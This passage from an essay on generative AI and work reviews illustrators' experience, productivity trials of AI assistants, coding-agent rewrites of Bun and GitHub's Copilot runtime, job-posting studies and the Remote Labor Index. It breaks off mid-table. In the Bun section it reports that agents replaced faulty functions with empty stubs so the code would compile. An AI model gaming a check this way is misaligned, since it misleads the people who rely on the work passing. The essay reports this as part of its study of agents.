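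Employers can also make the choice for them. SmarterArticles retells a *Straits Times* report about Ain Moses, a 25-year-old in Malaysia who was hired as an illustrator by a publisher that then had her write AI prompts and tidy up the results. Her Instagram post about it got around seven million views and brought her commissions for a storybook and theme-park characters, and she resigned. Some clients evidently still wanted a person to draw for them, but few illustrators can find such clients by going viral. Creative workers described similar changes in Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*. AI had made some of them more productive, but employers often asked them to review its output instead of making their own, which they felt devalued their work.

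### Clients who arrive with a generated picture

In the AOI survey, 62% of illustrators had received AI-generated images in a brief or a mood board, a collection of pictures showing the look a client wants. These images can help both sides, because clients often struggle to describe a picture in words, as Elgammal's artists do, and a generated image can show what they mean by "dark but friendly". The client may also reject some bad ideas before the illustrator starts drawing.

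However, 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI picture. In these cases, the client has already used AI for much of the work an illustrator does in the sketching stage, and wants a person to fix or finish the picture. The equivalent in translation is post-editing, for which clients pay less. Of the illustrators surveyed, 31% faced demands for lower fees and 27% were asked to deliver sooner, although the survey doesn't show how many of these requests came with an AI picture.

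Suppose an illustrator charges £600 for a picture that takes ten hours, including two for rough sketches. If the client's AI picture makes the sketches unnecessary, the illustrator can lower the fee to £480 and still earn £60 an hour. But if the illustrator then spends an extra hour working out why the figure's arm looks wrong and persuading the client to change the pose, the hourly rate falls to about £53. If the client will pay only £400 for those nine hours, it falls to about £44. The illustrator's hourly pay has then dropped by more than a quarter, but the survey's definition of work lost to AI doesn't cover this because the illustrator still got the commission.

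## AI assistants: whether novices or experts gain more

Most professionals, including illustrators who still get commissions, can use AI in their own work. The 2022 argument implies only a modest gain for experts, because AI speeds up only some parts of the job, and it doesn't cover beginners. Researchers have tested both groups in randomised trials, where chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a difference in speed or quality is probably due to the AI.

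### Early trials in writing and customer support

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial from early 2023 with 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. People from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

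On the second task, the group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group with it took 11 minutes less and got grades 18% higher. Among ChatGPT users, people who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points and saved about ten minutes. People who had done well saved about as much time, but their grades stayed the same. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so their own writing skill mattered much less when they used it.

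The reason is that most of them let ChatGPT do the writing. A third submitted its text unedited, and another 53% edited it but spent only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. People who edited longer did not get higher grades, and ChatGPT users' essays scored no better than unedited ChatGPT text that the researchers mixed in with them. This looks more like ordering a finished text than using a professional's tool, and an employer could reasonably ask what the professional had added. However, the tasks required neither accurate facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked that kind of knowledge.

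In customer support, the worker has to stay in the conversation. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by chat for a large business-software company. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced solved 30% more. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The company introduced the assistant to different workers at different times, not in a randomised trial, so some of the effect could have another cause.

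The data also suggest that beginners gained so much because the assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers. Less skilled workers who used it began to write more like highly skilled ones. Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months who didn't. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to solve the common ones, and the assistant had too few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

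Top workers followed the suggestions more and more closely, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. If they stop coming up with their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also reports signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

### Trials of code completion

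*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the first trial with programmers, which found a large time saving on a small task. In 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelancers on Upwork to write a simple web server, gave some of them GitHub Copilot, and paid them all more the faster they finished. Thirty-five people in each group completed the task, in an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is a saving of 55.8%, with a plausible range of 21% to 89%.

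Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more, but the link fell just short of statistical significance. People who programmed for more hours a day also benefited more, which is hard to explain by inexperience alone. Writing a basic web server is also close to a best case for AI, because AI models' training data contain many examples.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work instead. They combined the results of trials involving 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Those who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests a week, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Only Microsoft supplied data on experience, and the table shows how much each group's output rose there. A commit is a saved change to the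 code, and a build is an attempt to turn the code into a working program.

| Programmers at Microsoft | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | +39% | +27% | +35% |
| Longer time at the company | +13% | +8% | +9% |
| Junior level | +40% | +21% | +29% |
| Senior level | +7% | +16% | +13% |

Newer and more junior programmers gained more on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Part of the gap may also come from how much people used Copilot. The estimates count anyone who ever tried it as a user, and longer-serving Microsoft employees were more likely to try it and then stop. Even so, the pattern matches the results for writing and customer support. Cui and colleagues mention one exception, a study of entrepreneurs by Otis and others in which the most productive people benefited most.

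Several of the researchers in both programming studies worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Cui and colleagues nevertheless report results unfavorable to Copilot, such as a fall of about 17% in the share of builds that succeeded among Copilot users at Accenture.

### Experienced programmers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models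 of early 2025.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. Peng and colleagues' freelancers erred in the other direction, guessing that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, which was less than the measured gain. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are therefore poor evidence.

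Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well, and they complained that it lacked information about their projects' unwritten rules.

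The trial had only 16 participants, and the plausible range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might have saved a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. Within those limits, the trial supports the 2022 argument's expectation that experts would gain little at first, and even suggests that they could lose time instead.

### Why the gains differ

A little algebra helps to explain these results. Suppose a task takes a worker T minutes without AI. Prompting the AI and checking its draft takes r minutes. With probability p the draft is usable, and otherwise the worker throws it away and does the task by hand. The average time with AI is then

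r + (1 − p) × T

so the AI saves time only if p × T is greater than r.

Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes for a task on a familiar project, prompting and checking take 30 minutes, and 40% of drafts are usable. With AI, the task takes 66 minutes on average, 10% longer than without it. A newcomer to the project might need 180 minutes without AI. With the same 30 minutes of prompting and checking, the newcomer's average falls to 138 minutes, a saving of 23%. The expert gains less because they spend time reading and rejecting code they could have written quickly. This fits METR's trial, especially the finding that programmers lost more time on familiar tasks. It also fits Jeremy Howard's complaint in 2022 that fixing the AI's code took longer than writing it.

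The calculation assumes that the newcomer can tell which drafts are usable. A newcomer who accepts every draft finishes in 30 minutes, but 60% of the work is bad. The ability to judge drafts matters less if the assistant mostly passes on good common practice, because then nearly every suggestion is usable. Novices gain a lot from such an assistant, while experts, who already know this practice, gain almost nothing or are drawn towards a worse answer than their own. The results for customer support and for the writing tasks fit this explanation best.

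Experts have an advantage when drafts are often wrong and the mistakes are hard to see. They can also hand over larger tasks, because they can check the result. If a task would take an expert 20 hours and prompting and checking take three, a system that succeeds 40% of the time still saves five hours on average. A novice who can't check the result can't safely hand over the task. Experts should therefore gain more, but the early trials could hardly have shown this, because most used short tasks or tools that completed a few lines at a time.

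Better models raise p, the share of drafts that are usable. If p is 90%, the expert's one-hour task takes 36 minutes, down from 66, and the newcomer's takes 48. The newcomer still saves more time, but the expert now saves 40% instead of losing time.

### METR's follow-up

METR's own data suggest such a change. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero.

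METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, and an increasing share did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

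Leaving tasks out of a trial can greatly change the saving it measures. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. A trial that includes only the nine small tasks shows a saving of 5%. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19. Some programmers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the hourly pay from $150 to $50, which may have put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

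The first trial already had this kind of selection. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting important or daunting tasks, for fear of having to do them without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore have applied only to tasks that people were willing to do without AI.

METR has since looked for other ways to measure the gain. In May, METR (2026) described a survey about speed and the value of work, but warned that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately. Another approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation rests on the doubtful assumption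 that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In the 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work but took longer to finish.

So experienced programmers are probably faster with AI now, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much faster, and the early trials can't supply one. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says the productivity studies it reviews tested code completion or chat rather than agents. That isn't quite true of METR's 2025 trial, whose participants could use Cursor's agent, but it is true of the trials in which novices gained most.

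Outside programming, the improvement looks slower. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models and found that each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by 8%. At that rate, three years of progress would cut it by about 22%. The gains were considerably smaller when the work required an AI system to use other software over several steps, though agents have since become much better at this.

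### Work beyond the worker's own training

Newer trials also test whether AI lets people do work that they could not do before. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, randomly gave AI to some of 673 IT apprentices in their final year at German vocational schools. AI improved the apprentices' results on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points. The gains tended to be larger on the tasks that apprentices did worst without AI, which is what we would expect if AI mainly supplies what a novice lacks.

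Apprentices who knew more about AI also generally gained more, so skill with the tool matters as well as skill in the trade. Borg (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with programmers in late 2024. AI assistants cut the median time by 30.7%, but by close to 60% for people highly skilled at using AI. An experienced worker who rarely uses AI may therefore gain less than a beginner who uses it every day, simply because the beginner is better at using it.

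An AI assistant can improve people's work outside their field without bringing it up to an expert's level. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues asked 573 consultants to do data-science tasks that were outside their field and that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, but they did not match expert data scientists.

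An agent can make that difference harder to see. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent to analyse data and described their thinking aloud as they worked. Expertise had more effect on whether the result was valid and they could defend it than on whether they produced something that looked complete. Experts broke the job into parts, directed the agent and questioned what it produced, while novices pasted in the task and accepted the answer. The study is too small to estimate the size of this effect reliably, but a trial that counts finished tasks would miss it and could make novices' gains look larger than they are. This objection partly applies to Cui and colleagues' count of pull requests, although at Microsoft reviewers approved a larger share of the code after programmers adopted Copilot.

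Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others within one person's job. Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, gave 128 employees of an industrial company three tasks: acquiring knowledge, packaging it and creating it. Those with AI were faster at all three. They also did better work when packaging and creating knowledge, with the improvement mainly among weaker performers, but their work acquiring knowledge was worse and varied more in quality from person to person. One possible reason is that people can see when a document is badly organised but can't tell that a fact is wrong just by reading it.

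Workers cannot always tell in advance which tasks AI will do badly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a trial of 758 knowledge workers conducted with Boston Consulting Group, found that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed equally difficult. A worker therefore needs to know the subject well enough to notice when the AI has failed, even on a task that looks easy.

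### What workers learn while using AI

If AI also taught novices to do the work, they would be at less of a disadvantage in judging it. In customer support, novices did learn something from an AI assistant. When a technical fault took the assistant offline, people who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

Wiles and colleagues found no such benefit. Once the consultants no longer had ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions than the group that had never used it. In a trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, those with AI finished only slightly faster and then scored 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who wrote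 the code themselves. But Brosch and colleagues found that AI did not reduce the apprentices' immediate understanding of their tasks.

Support workers may have learned more because they saw a suggested reply and the customer's reaction to it many times a day. The consultants and engineers worked on a few unfamiliar problems and could get an answer from AI without figuring out why it was right.

A longer trial with patent lawyers found that experience made a difference. Nordqvist (2026) describes the trial in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Independent attorneys scored the lawyers' drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to an AI drafting assistant raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. If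 scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.38 would move a lawyer from the middle of the group ahead of about 65% of colleagues without the assistant.

The researchers also tested the lawyers' judgement without AI, and on this test most of the improvement was among experienced lawyers. Only 91 lawyers completed the whole trial, so the result could partly reflect who stayed. If this holds more widely, experienced lawyers get better at checking the AI's drafts as they use it, while beginners produce better drafts but learn less about what makes a draft good.

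## Coding agents and the hiring of junior staff

Programmers have moved further than most professionals from using AI as a tool to ordering finished work from it. In 2022 they had code completion, and by 2026 they were giving agents projects that would once have taken a team a year. If ordering finished work from AI reduces hiring more than using it as a tool does, the difference should appear in programming before most other occupations.

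### From a line of code to a whole program

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tracks this change by how long the tasks take skilled people. The researchers timed people on software tasks, then worked out the task length at which a model succeeded in 50% of attempts. That length was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and similar models, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would reach almost 15 hours after three more doublings, or 21 months.

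Some jobs in 2026 were much longer than that. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The language Rust catches many such mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

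Sumner and the model Claude spent about three hours discussing how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language, which produced a written guide. After a trial on three files, Sumner had as many as 64 agents at a time work on all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. At one point, about 16,000 errors kept the program from compiling.

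The old program served as an exact brief because the new one had to do the same things. Checking the new program was also easy because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked in either language. The 2022 forecast that programmers would be safe for longer was based on the assumption that a person had to check the code, but here the tests did most of the checking.

The agents still needed a lot of supervision. At first they undid each other's changes, and when Sumner wanted everything to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner corrected the instructions and ran the agents again instead of repairing the code by hand. Even after the new version had passed every test, users and developers found 19 things that had worked before and no longer did. For example, one feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the released one because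 some of its code was inside a check. Zig always runs the code inside that kind of check, but Rust leaves out the similar-looking check when it builds the released version.

At list prices, the translation cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which puts the cost at $55,000 per engineer-year, plus Sumner's own time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner had a reason to show the model at its best. It also isn't clear that any engineer lost work, because Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on the translation and would have kept fixing crashes instead.

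GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in a similar way. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub of Microsoft, did most of it with support from a team, and estimated that it took $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of his own time. He thought a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents, so this too may be work that nobody would have paid people to do. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that people reviewed the changes in 128 pull requests. These averaged over 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers probably relied heavily on automated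 tests.

Rewriting an existing program is close to a best case for coding agents. Engineer's Codex points out that for a new product, nobody can test in advance whether a screen "feels" right or whether a feature should exist. Even in a rewrite, agents tend to miss undocumented behavior in the old program.

### An expert still writes the orders

Sumner and Toub were ordering work, but not in the way a self-published author orders a book cover. The programmer Willison (2026) called the Bun port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and the sophistication was in the brief and the checking. One of Sumner's main decisions, to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, came from experience. Sumner had started Bun in 2021 by translating another program by hand, line by line.

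Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar division of work in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Yet people from every major occupation got code written, so people no longer need training in programming to order a program, though lacking it may limit how large a program they can order safely.

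An expert also has a better idea of which jobs an agent can finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

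OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned to hand over only suitable tasks, the success rate would have risen without any improvement in the agents. If they began delegating harder tasks, the rate understates the improvement. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did little high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

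However, a team may need fewer people even if people remain central to its work. In the same OpenAI report, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that the people who write the orders think they could manage with fewer colleagues.

### How much work people hand over

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that classify conversations with Claude, found in September 2025 that people handed over a complete task in 39% of conversations, up from 27% about eight months earlier. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer measure from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The measure counts tokens, the word fragments that models process. Tokens are "agentic" if they belong to a response that ends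 with the model using other software, for instance to run code or open a file. The agentic share rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

Token counts exaggerate how often people hand over work, because agents use so many tokens. In a sample from June to October 2026, agent and coding requests accounted for two-thirds of all tokens but only about a quarter of requests. Agent requests averaged about 48,000 tokens and coding requests about 61,000, compared with about 9,500 for other requests. Even the number of requests can overstate this, because a single job can involve many requests and a database lookup counts as agentic.

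### Share prices and job postings

Borri and colleagues wanted to know whether companies that agents affect more also hire less. Nobody publishes how much each company uses agents, so they inferred it from share prices. For each company they estimated

r = α + β × F + γ × m + ε

where r is the return on its shares in a given week, F is the growth in agentic tokens that week and m is the return on the whole stock market, with both returns measured above the interest on safe assets. α is a constant and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. They call β the company's agentic beta. It is positive if the shares tend to do better than the market would predict in weeks when agent use grows quickly. Suppose agent use grows by 36% more than usual in one week, which is a typical fluctuation, and the shares gain an extra 0.5%. Beta is then 0.5/36, or about 0.014.

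Each beta uses 26 weeks of returns. Borri and colleagues compared the betas with 34.8 million American job postings from 1,784 listed companies, allowing for industry, company size, recent performance and other characteristics. Companies whose beta was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over the next nine.

Another test uses the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, after which agent use grew quickly. Borri and colleagues fixed each company's beta just before the release. Until then, companies with high and low betas had followed similar trends in postings. Over the next six months, companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.7% fewer postings than otherwise expected, with a plausible range of roughly 1.6% to 7.8%.

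Borri and colleagues calculated a second beta for general AI use, based on total tokens, spending and active users. On its own, this beta predicted lower growth in postings only over nine months, and it did not predict lower growth at all once they included the agentic beta. If this is right, it supports the distinction between tools and ordered work, because chatbots and code completion count towards general use but mostly not towards agentic use. However, the two betas have a correlation of about 0.6, so their effects are difficult to separate.

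The table compares types of job posting in the six months after the release. Each figure is the difference in growth for a company whose agentic beta is one standard deviation higher, after allowing for its general AI beta.

| Type of posting | Postings of this type | Comparison postings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Six or more years of experience | +1.5% | −4.9% |
| Junior titles | −5.0% | −3.7% |
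| At most one year of experience | −3.3% | −3.5% |
| Expects the use of AI tools | −0.2% | −5.2% |

Senior jobs and jobs for very experienced people show no clear fall. But junior jobs did not clearly fall more than the rest, because the differences in those two rows are small enough to be chance. Junior and senior titles each make up only about a tenth of postings, so most of the decline was in jobs for people with a few years of experience. The data fit "experts are spared" better than "beginners are replaced".

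### Doubts about the share-price method

The pattern across industries and occupations is odd if agents caused the fall in postings. Agents are best known for programming, yet the link between beta and postings was small and statistically insignificant in high technology and telecommunications, and largest in health care. In the test around the release, postings for production and transport workers fell by 2.8%, slightly more than the 2.3% for managers and professionals, although coding agents cannot do physical work such as driving a lorry. Borri and colleagues also tried three existing measures of how much AI could do in each occupation, and none reliably predicted where postings would fall.

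They take this as a sign that the effect is widespread. But companies with a high beta could equally have been about to hire less for some other reason. A general slowdown at a company might also leave senior jobs intact, because a firm can put off hiring a third analyst more easily than it can do without a head of department.

One possible reason is the timing of the 26 weeks before the release, which began at the end of March 2025. In early April, American tariff announcements sent share prices down sharply, before prices recovered. Agentic use on OpenRouter happened to surge at the same time, from 0.2 trillion tokens in March to 1.5 trillion in May, before falling back in June. Companies sensitive to tariffs could therefore have received high betas. The equation removes movements of the market as a whole, but not the extra movement of such companies. Against this explanation, Borri and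 colleagues still found an effect, though a smaller one, when they recalculated the betas every month, and the result held under several other ways of calculating them.

OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's token use, so its weekly growth may be a poor measure of growth in agent use overall. Growth in agentic use of models that anyone can download had almost no correlation (0.04) with growth in agentic use of other models, although both should reflect the spread of agents. Only the beta for the other models predicted job postings. Borri and colleagues conclude that the most advanced models matter most, but such a low correlation also suggests that the weekly figures are very noisy.

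There is some evidence that the betas measure exposure to agents, since companies with higher betas were more likely to mention AI agents in their later reports to investors. The average chance of a mention within six months was 5.5%, and it was 1.4 percentage points higher for companies with a beta one standard deviation higher. The link is weak, since most companies with high betas still did not mention agents.

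The study also can't measure how many jobs agents have eliminated in total. It compares companies with each other, so it misses any effect that is the same for all of them. After nine months, average postings had grown by about 7% in the quarter of companies with the lowest betas and fallen by about 1% in the quarter with the highest, so the most exposed companies had mostly missed out on growth. Average advertised pay did not fall, but having fewer junior postings would by itself raise the average.

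### Young workers and total employment

In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The losses were in occupations where people used AI mainly to automate tasks, not in those where they used it mainly to augment their work. The paper was revised in August 2026, and Borri and colleagues summarise it as showing weaker employment growth among young workers, mostly because companies hired fewer of them.

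In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger use résumés and job postings to identify companies that have begun recruiting people to build generative AI into their work. They find that junior employment at these companies has declined relative to other companies. The companies may differ in other ways, for instance by reorganising at the same time, but at least this measure of adoption is based on their recruitment rather than their share price.

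These results are more specific to beginners than those of Borri and colleagues. The studies may not conflict, because age, job title and required experience are different measures. A 25-year-old with three years in a job, for example, is young but no longer a beginner. The studies also cover different periods. Most of the fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported came before agents were common, so agents can't explain it.

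Interest rates may explain part of that earlier fall. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, just as ChatGPT was spreading. Technology companies that had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap then cut back. Companies usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so cutbacks hurt young people most, whatever the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks to each company, but higher rates could still have made a company cancel software projects while keeping its accountants. Rates are less likely to explain what happened after September 2025, when the Federal Reserve was lowering them.

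Studies of employment as a whole have found little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to Danish records for 11 occupations, including software development, and found essentially no change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives in four countries. Most reported that AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years, though on average the executives surveyed expected small cuts in the next three. According to a summary by Borri and colleagues, Hampole and colleagues find that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that workers moving to other tasks and growth at companies that adopt AI offset much of the loss.

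A large loss of jobs among beginners can easily go unnoticed in such totals. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of all employees, a 13% fall in their number would reduce total employment by about 0.3%. Total employment often changes by more than that within a few months for ordinary reasons. The Danish study also ended before agents spread, and executives who have stopped hiring beginners may not think of that as an effect on employment.

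### How people become experts without junior work

Companies have usually paid for training by having beginners do simple but useful work. Suppose a beginner costs a company $100,000 a year in pay and supervision, and does work that would otherwise cost $80,000 a year. Over two years, training that person costs the company $40,000. If the employee is then worth $30,000 a year more than their pay, the company recovers the cost in 16 months.

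If an agent can do the beginner's work for $20,000 a year, the same training costs $160,000, and the company needs more than five years to recover that money. Many employees leave before then. Each company would do better to hire people others have trained, but this works only if enough other companies keep training them. A shortage of experts would not necessarily solve the problem, because it would also raise experts' pay, so much of the benefit would go to the trained employee.

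The calculation assumes that beginners keep doing the same work. A beginner with an agent may produce work worth far more than $20,000 a year, or start on harder jobs sooner. Some beginners may accept lower pay in return for training, as apprentices often do. But beginners would need to learn to judge work they have not done themselves, and trials so far have had mixed results on whether people learn much while AI is helping them.

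Sumner learned how to plan a large translation by making one by hand, and a programmer who starts today may never have a reason to do that. The effect on the supply of experts would take years to appear. Someone who fails to find a first job in 2026 would otherwise have had six years of experience by 2032, enough for the kind of job posting that Borri and colleagues found agents had not reduced. By then agents may be able to do much of that work too, in which case fewer companies will need experienced programmers.

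## The Remote Labor Index: AI agents given real freelance commissions

In the rewrite of Bun, an automatic test suite did most of the checking. Most commissions have no such tests, so a client who orders an animation or a floor plan has to look at the result and decide whether it is worth paying for. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on jobs of this kind. Scale AI says the index uses freelance work because it has clear briefs, prices and deliverables.

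### How the test works

For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After checking about 550 projects, they kept 240, including a few from other sources. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The work includes video, 3D models, graphic design, audio, architecture, games and data analysis.

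An agent gets the brief, the input files, and an instruction not to ask questions. Human judges compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The judges make one overall decision instead of filling in a checklist, because a design can meet every listed requirement and still look amateurish. If the professional's version has a small flaw, they forgive the same flaw in the AI's.

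Three judges assess each project, and the majority decides. Individual judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every success themselves. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no good work that the judges had wrongly rejected. But with only 50 checks, the true share of wrong rejections could be as high as 5.8%, so the earliest scores, all below 3%, could be several points too low.

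### A ring with a different stone

One client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends. The client asked for a new 3D model of the ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. The input files were a photo of the original ring and a table of its specifications.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, describes how agents now do such a job. The agent works on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work. It can write code or operate the programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. For the ring, it has to change the setting as well as the stone, because the prongs (the small metal claws that hold the stone) must fit the new shape. A second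 agent then opens the files as a demanding client would and compares them with the brief. The first agent keeps revising until the second agent accepts the work or the money runs out. Each project can take up to 24 hours and up to $50 of AI use, or $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5, which costs more to run.

Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but its rounded prongs looked like a shortcut, and the Center for AI Safety did not consider it acceptable as finished work. A jeweller making the ring from the 3D model would probably notice the prongs, though someone glancing at a small picture might miss them.

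Another brief is for a flat, two-dimensional animated advertisement, about 60 seconds long, for a tree-care company. The only input file is a recorded voiceover, so the agent has to invent every scene and time it to the words. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at a tree-care animation like this. The models of July 2026 produced smoother movement that followed the voiceover better, but Fable 5's version still wasn't good enough for a client to accept.

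### Scores from October 2025 to July 2026

The table shows selected results from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's official leaderboard. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| AI system | Results published | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.83% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.67% | 4 |
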